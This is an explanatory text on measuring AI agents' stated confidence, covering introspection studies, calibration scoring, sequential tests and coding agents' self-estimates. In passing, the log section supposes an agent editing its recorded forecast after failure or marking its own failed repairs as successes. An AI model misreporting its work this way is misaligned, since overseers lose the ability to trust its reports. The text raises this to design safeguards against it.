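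Kadavath and colleagues measured the probability a model assigns to "true" by showing it a question with its own proposed answer, offering "(A) True" and "(B) False", and comparing the probabilities of the two letters. This adds only one short step but requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't expose. Most of the results were near 50% and badly calibrated without worked examples, but calibration was reasonable with 20. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question also helped, though less on long answers such as code.

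A simpler version uses the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than these probabilities, while other studies found the reverse. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed how both could happen by keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average probability of the answer's words was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the full prompt that had produced the answer. These probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones in 57% of pairs with the bare question and 76% with the full prompt. Stated confidence did so in 70% of pairs, which was better than the probabilities with the bare question but worse than those with the full prompt.

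A probe needs access to the model's internal activity and a large set of answers marked right or wrong. For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added an output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged. After training on trivia, P(IK) was higher for a trivia question the model usually got right than for one it usually got wrong in 86% of pairs. The result was better still on arithmetic, but only 69% on writing code and 61% on supplying the last word of a passage. Training on all four kinds of task raised the code and last-word results to 88% and 85%. A probe that the engineer trains on disk faults may therefore be a poor guide to network faults.

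P(IK) responded to new information. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they placed an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, without any training on such material. An agent's confidence should rise in the same way after it opens the relevant log.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022) studied models with at most 52 billion parameters, and most of its tests used models trained only to predict text. It set aside asking the model to state its confidence as a number after early experiments brought no major gains. That has since become a standard method, partly because so many models are available only through services that return only text. Models now also reason at length before they answer, so it matters more than it did in 2022 whether the confidence is obtained before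 or after the model works out its answer. An agent's success also depends on servers and tools, as well as on what the model knows.

### Whether the number comes from inside

An agent could arrive at a confidence of 80% by using information from its own processing, or by noticing, as an outsider could, that the question looks easy. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces the process, mainly in the open model Gemma 3 27B, to find out whether the model works out its confidence only when asked, or forms an assessment as it answers and retrieves it later.

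The evidence favoured retrieval. A signal of confidence was present at the line break just after the answer, before the model reached the request for a rating. When the researchers copied the activity at that point from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The stored signal also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's words did not explain.

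The stated confidence therefore draws on a stored assessment, but that assessment could still rest on things an outsider can see, such as how obscure the question is. It also need not match what a probe finds. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a result by Miao and Ungar that the direction a probe uses to predict accuracy is almost at right angles to the direction behind stated confidence. Within a single model, the probe's prediction and the stated confidence can therefore change separately.

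Philosophers use the term privileged access for knowledge of one's own states that others can't get in the same way. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of knowing that you are hungry without watching what you do. It contrasts this with a model that seemed to know its own temperature setting. The model generally reports a high temperature when users ask for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the actual setting, so its report reflects the style of the text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models' estimates of their own temperature were no better than chance, and no better than another model's estimates.

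Other models can usually predict whether a model's answer is correct as well as the model itself can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B predicted which questions Llama3-70B would get right better than Llama3-70B did. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that such comparisons hide some self-knowledge, because models succeed and fail on the same questions about 75% to 80% of the time, so they looked at questions that one model got right and another got wrong. On facts, probes that read a model's own activity beat those that read another model's in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. On maths they had no advantage. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar small effect with two models, A and B: model A's average P(IK) was 46% on trivia that only A got right and 41% on trivia that only B got right. A model seems to have a little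 private information about what it remembers, but there is no sign so far that it has any about whether its reasoning is sound.

Models may have information about their own behaviour that other models lack. In *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), models predicted their own behaviour, such as their choices in ethical dilemmas, better than other models could predict it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than other models trained on the same data.

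### Tests of introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set out four criteria for saying that a model introspects when it describes its own state:

- Accuracy: the description is right.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state. A model that calls itself a language model only because training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
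- Internality: the influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. An agent that lowers its confidence after rereading three failed commands is only reading its transcript.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its state internally before reporting it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love", it may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything.

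Lindsey recorded the activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed it. They almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

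In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's reply. Claude called it an accident, but accepted it as intended if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread beforehand. Kadavath and colleagues had assumed in 2022 that models couldn't tell their own words from words someone else had inserted, and this result is evidence that some models now sometimes can. Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail and that the experiments offer only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

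In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such results show less than they seem to. They hold that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the model represents its own representations instead of merely using them. They first re-examined studies in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models, so the models may have predicted the labels without using information about their own activity.

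For injected concepts, the researchers added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept but nobody alters its activity. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual, not that someone had altered their activity. The researchers couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models. They add that even a perfect score wouldn't establish introspection, because a one-line rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity gets too strong could also be accurate.

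Open-weight models can fail even to report that their internal activity has been altered. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activity of eight such models, with up to 15 billion parameters, and none could tell altered runs from unaltered ones better than chance. Ferrara also trained probes on the same activity in two of the models, and these detected the change with 75% and 96% accuracy. One of the eight models gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence in that answer was lower when its activity had been altered, enough to tell the altered run from the unaltered one in 65% of pairs.

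*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) found a mechanism that can produce such reports. The researchers kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten positions or nowhere, and asked the model for the position or "none". Three open models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. With no injection, they correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time. The researchers had selected the concepts that models detected best, which may help explain why these models succeeded where Ferrara's failed.

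The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text. A group of 32 "gate" heads influences whether the model reports anything, and one or two "router" heads help select the position. When they reset the gate heads, the models reported fewer positions, even though the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore hold the information without reporting it, much as Ferrara found.

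Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't go through the text, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. So part of their disagreement with Singh and colleagues is about what "introspection" means. The experiments by Zou and colleagues make it less likely that the models were only reacting to a disturbance, since random changes of the same size didn't produce correct positions. But an injected concept is an artificial event, and nobody has shown that an agent uses this mechanism when it states a confidence of 80%. The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues come closer to testing whether it does.

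### What a useful confidence requires

The engineer can use the agent's figures without settling any of this first. A confidence can be useful even if the agent didn't introspect to produce it, as long as she couldn't have got the same information more easily. She already has the past success rate for each type of fault. If the agent's figures are no better than those rates at distinguishing good repairs from bad ones, she can stop asking for them.

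Many confidence signals predict correctness barely better than simple features of the question or answer do. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe of a small model's activity beat simple features of the question by at most about 3 points. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer could match or beat such probes.

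However, the success rate can't distinguish between two attempts at the same fault, and the agent's own confidence may help there. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), probes applied early in the reasoning added little to a measure of question difficulty, but they could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. To check whether the agent's confidence is similarly useful, the engineer can have the agent attempt the same faults several times on test servers and see whether its confidence is higher for the attempts that work.

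A good calibration record is not enough to show that an agent's stated confidence reflects doubts the agent leaves out of its report. For example, an agent could be calibrated about whether a repair will last seven days while privately expecting it to fail within a month.

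## Scoring stated confidence against outcomes

Once an engineer has defined the event that an agent's 80% confidence refers to, she can check how often such events happen. She needs a log of forecasts and results, and a way to score one against the other.

### The log

Each line of the log holds a claim, the probability the agent gave it, the time, the model version, the rule for deciding the outcome, and eventually the result:

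| Claim | Probability | Stated | Model version | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The login service stays up | 0.9 | 3 June, 14:02 | 4.1 | Passes every hourly check for seven days | 1 |
| The billing database stays up | 0.6 | 3 June, 16:40 | 4.1 | Same | 0 |
| The mail server stays up | 0.9 | 5 June, 09:15 | 4.1 | Same | Unresolved: retired 8 June |

The version matters because a score that combines results from two models doesn't accurately describe either one. Writing down the rule for judging outcomes in advance prevents arguments about whether a service that missed one check "stayed up".

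The agent has to commit to its probability before anyone knows the outcome. If it can change 90% to 30% after the checks fail, the log will make it look better calibrated than it was, but the engineer had to act on the 90%. A program should therefore copy each forecast to a file that the agent can't edit.

The engineer also has to decide which repairs to count before she knows how they turned out. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) points out that choosing cases by their outcomes can force any result. If she counts only failures, the success rate is zero whatever confidence the agent stated. She can safely choose by anything known before the outcome, such as the type of fault.

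Some repairs never get a result, and leaving them out can bias the record. For example, people are more likely to retire a server that keeps crashing, so the repairs without a result may have failed more often. Suppose the agent gives each of 50 repairs an 80% chance of success, and 32 of the 40 with a result succeed. The agent looks perfectly calibrated on those 40, but the success rate for all 50 could be anywhere from 64%, if the 10 missing repairs all failed, to 84%, if they all succeeded. The engineer should report that range.

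ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, faced a similar problem when they tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. If a model refused to answer, they gave it a random answer with 25% confidence. Dropping the refusals would have flattered the models that refused most often on hard questions.

The agent shouldn't judge its own results. If it misread the server's logs while making a repair, it may well misread them again when checking the repair. Suppose it states 90% confidence in each repair, fixes 70% of faults, and wrongly marks half of its failed repairs as successes. Its recorded success rate will be 85%, so it will appear overconfident by 5 points instead of 20.

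A separate program is better at marking answers, but someone should check its marking too. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had people re-mark 200 answers that programs had already marked. The people and the programs agreed on 195. In the other five, the program had marked a correct maths answer wrong because of its formatting.

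### Scoring 40 repairs

Suppose the log now holds 40 repairs with results. The agent gave 20 of them a 90% chance of success, and 14 succeeded. It gave the other 20 a 60% chance, and 8 succeeded. In total, 22 of the 40 (55%) succeeded.

A reliability diagram plots success rate against stated confidence. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. An agent with points at (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4) is overconfident, so both points lie below the diagonal.

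Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It groups the forecasts into bins and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ<sub>k</sub> (n<sub>k</sub>/N) · |c<sub>k</sub> − o<sub>k</sub>|

Here N is the total number of forecasts, n<sub>k</sub> is the number of forecasts in bin k, and c<sub>k</sub> and o<sub>k</sub> are the mean confidence and success rate of those forecasts. In this log, the gap between confidence and success rate is 0.20 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.20.

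The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y:

B = (1/N) Σ (p − y)<sup>2</sup>

Lower scores are better. A success scores 0.01 at 90% confidence and 0.16 at 60%, while a failure scores 0.81 at 90% and 0.36 at 60%. The agent's total is 14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 8 × 0.16 + 12 × 0.36 = 10.6, and dividing by 40 gives an average of 0.265. The agent would have done better by stating 50% every time, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

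In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split this score into three parts. If ō is the overall success rate and all the forecasts in a bin are the same,

B = Σ<sub>k</sub> (n<sub>k</sub>/N)(c<sub>k</sub> − o<sub>k</sub>)<sup>2</sup> − Σ<sub>k</sub> (n<sub>k</sub>/N)(o<sub>k</sub> − ō)<sup>2</sup> + ō(1 − ō).

The first part, reliability, measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. Here it is 0.20<sup>2</sup> = 0.040. The second part, resolution, measures how far the success rates in the bins differ from the overall rate, and a higher value is better. The bin rates of 70% and 40% are each 15 points from the overall 55%, so resolution is 0.15<sup>2</sup> = 0.0225. The third part, uncertainty, depends only on the overall success rate and is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Together they give 0.040 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.265.

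A Brier score means little without a baseline, because uncertainty varies between sets of tasks. On four-option questions, guessing at random with 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models. The best two scored 0.103, but five did worse than guessing.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Here, 14 of the 22 successes and 6 of the 18 failures had the higher of two confidence levels. Of the 396 possible pairs of a success and a failure, the success had higher confidence in 14 × 12 = 168, and the two were tied in 14 × 6 + 8 × 12 = 180. The AUROC is therefore (168 + 90)/396, or about 0.65.

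A forecaster who gave every repair a 55% chance would compare with the agent like this:

| Score | Agent | 55% every time |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.265 | 0.2475 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The constant forecast scores better than the agent on calibration and on the Brier score, but it is no better than chance for distinguishing repairs that succeed from those that fail. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because nobody knew the 55% success rate until the repairs were over. A fair baseline would use the success rate from earlier repairs.

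Ghosh and colleagues found a similar conflict in five small models. On 842 questions, the models' stated confidence had about half the expected calibration error (ECE) of a measure based on agreement between repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070). But it also had half the resolution, because it mostly stayed near the overall success rate of 28%. Agreement had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so choosing by ECE alone would have meant picking the less useful measure.

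When each measure was first scored on every test question for which it was available, the two calibration errors were 0.036 and 0.043, too close to separate. The gap appeared once the measures were compared on the same questions.

### Why a proper score rewards honest reports

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true credence. Suppose the agent's credence that a repair will hold is q, and it reports p. Its expected Brier penalty is

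q(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − q)p<sup>2</sup> = (p − q)<sup>2</sup> + q(1 − q).

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when p = q. With a credence of 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.33 for a report of 90%.

Other penalties that look reasonable can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, an agent with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60%, but only 0.40 for claiming certainty. ECE is not proper either, since an agent can get a perfect score by stating the overall success rate every time.

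The log score is also proper. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The agent's log score is 0.76, so it again does worse than the constant forecast of 55%, which scores 0.69. The two rules differ most on forecasts near 0 or 1. If something happens that the agent gave a 1% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.98, and at 0.1% it is barely higher, at 0.998. The log penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. The log score is therefore more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the risk that a command will delete the backups is 1% or 0.1%.

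Under the log score, one failure at 100% confidence makes the whole score infinite. This would happen often with current models. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence in 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. The simplest fix is to have the agent forecast between 1% and 99%.

Two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, as Henzi and Ziegel (2021) note in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*. An engineer should therefore choose a score before seeing the results.

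Ideally, the score would reflect how much errors harm the user. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that every decision based on a forecast generates its own proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is the loss from acting on that forecast. Every proper score splits into a calibration part and a part that depends on how well the forecasts sort the cases. For a decision's score, the calibration part equals the user's regret, which is how much she lost by not taking the better action at each level of stated confidence.

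A review takes 15 minutes and a bad repair wastes two hours, so the engineer accepts any repair with stated confidence above 87.5% without review. That includes all 20 repairs at 90%. She loses 12 hours to the six bad ones, when reviewing all 20 would have taken five. She reviews the 20 repairs at 60%, which is the right choice. Over the 40 repairs, she therefore lost seven hours because of miscalibration.

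A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to report its true confidence only if the forecaster is trying to score well. Computing a Brier score afterwards won't make an agent more honest, although developers can use the same formulas as training rewards.

### How little a small record proves

The agent may just have been unlucky. If each of the 20 repairs at 90% really had a 90% chance, the probability of 14 or fewer successes would be

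Σ<sub>i=0</sub><sup>14</sup> C(20, i) · 0.9<sup>i</sup> · 0.1<sup>20−i</sup> ≈ 0.011,

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i repairs out of 20. That is about 1%, which is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence. The other half of the log is weaker evidence, because eight or fewer successes out of 20 at a true chance of 60% would happen about 6% of the time.

Both calculations assume that the repairs are independent. If one bad software update caused all six failures at 90%, the agent made one mistake and the 1% greatly overstates the evidence.

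Detecting smaller errors requires much longer records. If the agent states 90% confidence and succeeds 85% of the time, the engineer needs about 250 repairs at that confidence to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Few companies will record that many repairs before the next model comes out.

Bins that are too fine can hide the same evidence. Suppose the agent had spread its 20 confident forecasts over five values between 88% and 92%, with four repairs at each. If the 14 successes were spread as evenly as possible, four groups would have three successes and one would have two. At a true chance of 90%, a group of four has three or fewer successes 34% of the time. It has two or fewer only 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five groups does is 24%, so no single group would give the engineer much reason to doubt the agent.

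Fine bins also inflate ECE, because it counts gaps due to luck as errors. A perfectly calibrated agent with 20 repairs at 90% and 20 at 60% would have an ECE of about 0.07 on average. With ten bins of four repairs each, the average would be about 0.17. The agent's ECE of 0.20 is well above the average for two bins but only slightly above the average for ten. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated samples of between 50 and 500 questions from one dataset and found that ECE varied much more across small samples than across large ones.

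Coarse confidence bins can hide errors by averaging them. Suppose an agent's repairs succeed 89% of the time when it states 81% confidence, and 81% of the time when it states 89% confidence. If there are equally many of each, a bin from 80% to 90% would show an average confidence and a success rate of 85%, and therefore no calibration error.

Even with hundreds of cases, the choice of bins affects the ECE. Ghosh and colleagues scored a probe on their 842 questions and got an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with ten. Most studies use bins of equal width, but most of these bins stay nearly empty because models use only a few round numbers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorts the forecasts by confidence and puts the same number in each bin. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds bins for as long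 as bins with higher confidence also have higher accuracy. The repair agent uses only two values, so one bin per value is enough. The Brier and log scores need no bins unless the engineer wants to split the scores into parts.

### Looking again as the log grows

The 1% figure is valid only if the engineer decided in advance to check after 20 repairs at 90%. In practice she will look at the log every morning, and each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Farran warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) that testing calibration every day at the 5% level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year, even if nothing changes. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel, standard tests at the 5% level gave false alarms up to 15% of the time when the user could stop as soon as the results looked convincing.

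Sequential tests solve this by turning the evidence into a bet against the agent. The engineer starts with a stake of 1. Before each repair, the agent states a probability p and she bets that the true chance is some lower number q. A success multiplies her stake by q/p, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If the agent's p is right, the expected multiplier is

p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1,

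so she can't expect to gain. A result that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then limits her luck. If the agent's figures are right, the probability that her stake will ever reach 1/α is at most α. She can look after every repair, raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the log gets. Statisticians call such a stake an e-value.

Suppose she bets that repairs given 90% confidence actually succeed 70% of the time. Each success multiplies her stake by 7/9, and each failure triples it. After 14 successes and six failures, her stake is (7/9)<sup>14</sup> × 3<sup>6</sup>, or about 21.6, which is just enough for an alarm. She was lucky to choose 70%, the success rate she later observed. If she had bet on 80%, her stake would have reached only 12.3.

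Even the lucky bet gives weaker evidence than the ordinary test. A stake of 21.6 corresponds to a probability of at most 1/21.6, or 4.6%, compared with 1% for the ordinary test, which allows only a single look. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that being able to stop at any time reduces power.

The engineer can change her bet before each repair, so she doesn't have to guess the right one at the start. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that estimates the calibration curve from past results and uses it to choose the next bet. The method is meant to replace the popular Hosmer-Lemeshow test, whose result can change with the choice of bins. In simulations, the new method detected slight miscalibration in samples of a practical size, but it was less powerful than the older test in a standard comparison.

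Delayed results complicate the betting. If a repair takes seven days to resolve, the agent makes new forecasts before the engineer knows how the old ones turned out, so she can't just multiply all the payoffs together. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, explain a solution from *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021). With one repair a day, she would keep seven separate stakes, one for each day of the week, and record the highest value each one reaches. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the average of these highest values has to reach about 106 instead of 20, which is a strong reason to choose an event that resolves quickly.

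Grob and colleagues used such tests on forecasts of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Forecasts were miscalibrated during certain periods, such as the financial crisis and the rise in inflation after the pandemic, but tests on the full record often missed this. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so an agent that was overconfident in March and underconfident in April may look calibrated when both months are scored together.

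Farran's own monitor looks for changes in calibration and estimates when they began. It would never flag an agent that was always 20 points overconfident, so it complements a calibration test but can't replace one. Its signal also fades as results from after a change enter the record used for comparison, so it has to catch a change fairly soon.

Scores can also change when the agent hasn't. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring credit-risk models, cites several studies in which the mix of cases affected measures of discrimination. If the company starts sending the repair agent only hard faults, the agent's AUROC may fall even though it judges each kind of fault as well as before. Recording the type of fault lets the engineer check for this.

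### What a good record proves

An agent could pass all of these tests for years, but statisticians have argued since the 1980s about how much that would prove. The debate began with Dawid's theorem about forecasters' expectations of their own calibration.

Dawid imagined a weather forecaster who gives a probability each day and learns the result before making the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability. Someone else picks days to check, using any rule that relies only on information available before the weather is known. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, if the checks go on forever, the difference between his average forecast and the actual frequency on the chosen days will shrink to zero. Under his own probabilities, each day's error (the outcome minus the forecast) has an expected value of zero, so he should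 expect the errors to average out in the long run.

Any coherent forecaster therefore expects to be calibrated, even one with absurd beliefs. In a comment published with the article, Joseph Kadane gave the example of a coherent forecaster who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one, and who will soon be badly wrong.

Dawid found his result disturbing. If 80% of temperatures turned out higher than the forecaster's medians, year after year, the forecaster would have to attribute this to chance. He also couldn't coherently learn to read his own 30% as 20%, because he already knew his track record when he said 30%. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat a computer program's, and change them when they don't match outcomes, even if doing so is incoherent. The engineer, by contrast, can correct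 the agent's figures from the log because she never assumed that the agent was right.

The theorem also depends on feedback, which a repair agent may not get if each repair goes to a new instance that can't see the log. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reports that without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if he considers them independent. For example, an agent might give each of 100 repairs a 50% chance of success because they all rely on a new tool that it thinks is equally likely to work every time or never. It should expect a success rate of either 0% or 100%, so a poor score on that batch wouldn't show that 50% was unreasonable.

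Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, but he left the question open. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none could, using an example in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast is x and x is at most 50%, the true chance of rain is x + 50%. When x is higher, the true chance is 100% − x. No forecast can equal the true chance under this rule. For example, it rains 80% of the time after a forecast of 30%, and 10% of the time after a forecast of 90%.

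Such a world is more plausible for repairs than for rain, because people act on the agent's forecasts. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) uses the term "leaky forecasts" for cases where someone who controls the event sees the forecast first, and explains that nobody can then guarantee calibration. If the engineer sends a senior colleague to help with every repair below 50%, those repairs will mostly succeed and the agent will look underconfident. The engineer could measure the agent's calibration fairly by hiding the forecasts for a random sample of repairs until the results are in.

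*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who can choose forecasts partly at random can get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration on any sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about what produces them. The result requires that nobody sees a forecast before its outcome is settled.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, explain the proof as a game between the forecaster and Nature. Nature chooses the weather, perhaps at random, and the forecaster may state only multiples of 1/k (0%, 10%, 20% and so on for k = 10). If he knew Nature's strategy, he could work out each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest allowed value. Over enough days, his expected calibration error (here the average squared gap) would be at most 1/k. He therefore has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies. The minimax theorem, a basic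 result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that a single randomised strategy guarantees the same bound against all of them, so he can use it without knowing what Nature will do.

A good calibration record is weak evidence that the forecaster knows the subject. If it rains every other day, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart (2023) compare it with a forecast of 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, which is also perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast.

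Stricter checks are of limited help. Scoring odd and even days separately would expose the constant forecast in that case, but not if the weather alternated between two wet days and two dry days. Foster and Vohra also describe a general result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test produces a result after a finite time and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing about the subject can also pass it with high probability.

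These theorems show what is possible in principle, but their strategies can be impractical. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a simple test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on ordinary computers. But an agent rarely faces outcomes chosen to defeat its forecasts, as they are in these proofs. If its success rate is steady and it can read its own log, it can become calibrated by stating its success rate so far as its confidence.

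Foster and Vohra point out that a proper score can show which of two forecasters did better, but can't validate a single forecaster, because nobody knows the best score that the events allow. They also describe a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks whether each forecaster stays calibrated when the cases are sorted by both forecasters' forecasts. An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing this test.

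For the repair agent, the obvious baseline is the past success rate for each type of fault, recorded before each repair. If the agent gets a better Brier score than this baseline over several hundred repairs, its stated confidence contains information that those rates leave out. If its score is worse, the engineer should check the agent's resolution before giving up on it, because miscalibration alone can make the score worse, as it did in the comparison with the constant 55%.

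## Judging how well current agents predict their own success

Agents that took on long tasks in 2026 mostly had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who gave every task the agent's average chance of success. The best models did much better on short questions and forecasts of world events. Developers replace models within months, so a pattern that recurs across several models is more useful than any single figure.

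### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues published the most detailed data on coding agents in February 2026. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. Three models attempted the tasks. For each model, other instances of it estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code or from the finished repair. These instances could read the code but not run it.

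| Model | Tasks solved | Mean estimate before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

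The models seemed slightly worse at telling good repairs from bad ones after seeing the finished code, although seeing it should help. Estimates made beforehand ranked a solved task above a failed one in 62% of pairs for GPT, 64% for Claude and 53% for Gemini. Estimates made afterwards did so in 58%, 55% and 51%. None of these differences is significant on its own. For GPT, the 95% interval is 50% to 75% for the early estimates and 46% to 70% for the late ones. All three models did worse afterwards, but if the timing made no difference, all three would still change in the same direction a quarter of the time.

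Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. On one task, the early estimate of success was 45% because the agent couldn't look up the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer saw code whose logic looked sound and estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

The researchers also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, but it fell more on tasks that Claude went on to solve (46 points) than on tasks that it failed (38 points). An engineer who stopped every run in which Claude lost confidence would have been at least as likely to discard a good repair as a bad one. GPT's calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19 over the same period, but only because its estimates fell. Its ability to tell successes from failures stayed close to chance. Gemini was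 a partial exception, as the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 49% to 64%.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly found that signals of uncertainty midway through long research tasks were of limited use for predicting failure. Agents on those tasks often abandoned the direction they were searching in, which may be part of the reason. Doubts about a direction are weak evidence about the final answer if the agent later drops that direction.

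### Asking for bugs

The last column of the table shows estimates from reviewers told to look for bugs first. On one task where the repair failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%. This kind of review cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

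The calibration error fell for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. That alone doesn't show that the reviewers found any real bugs. When nearly every estimate is too high, an instruction that leads the reviewer to lower all its estimates will also improve calibration.

Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured how far the new instruction lowered the estimates on solved and failed tasks separately. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on solved tasks and 12 on failed ones, so the engineer could have had the same benefit without the new instruction by subtracting 12 points from every estimate. Gemini's fell by 5 points on solved tasks and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, so for them the search for bugs seems to have improved discrimination as well. The evidence is weak, with p-values of 0.18 and 0.09, because Gemini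 solved only 22 tasks and Claude only 27.

A second opinion from another company's model helped little. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and that prediction was right only 13% of the time. When the reviewers looked for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Choosing which problems to attempt

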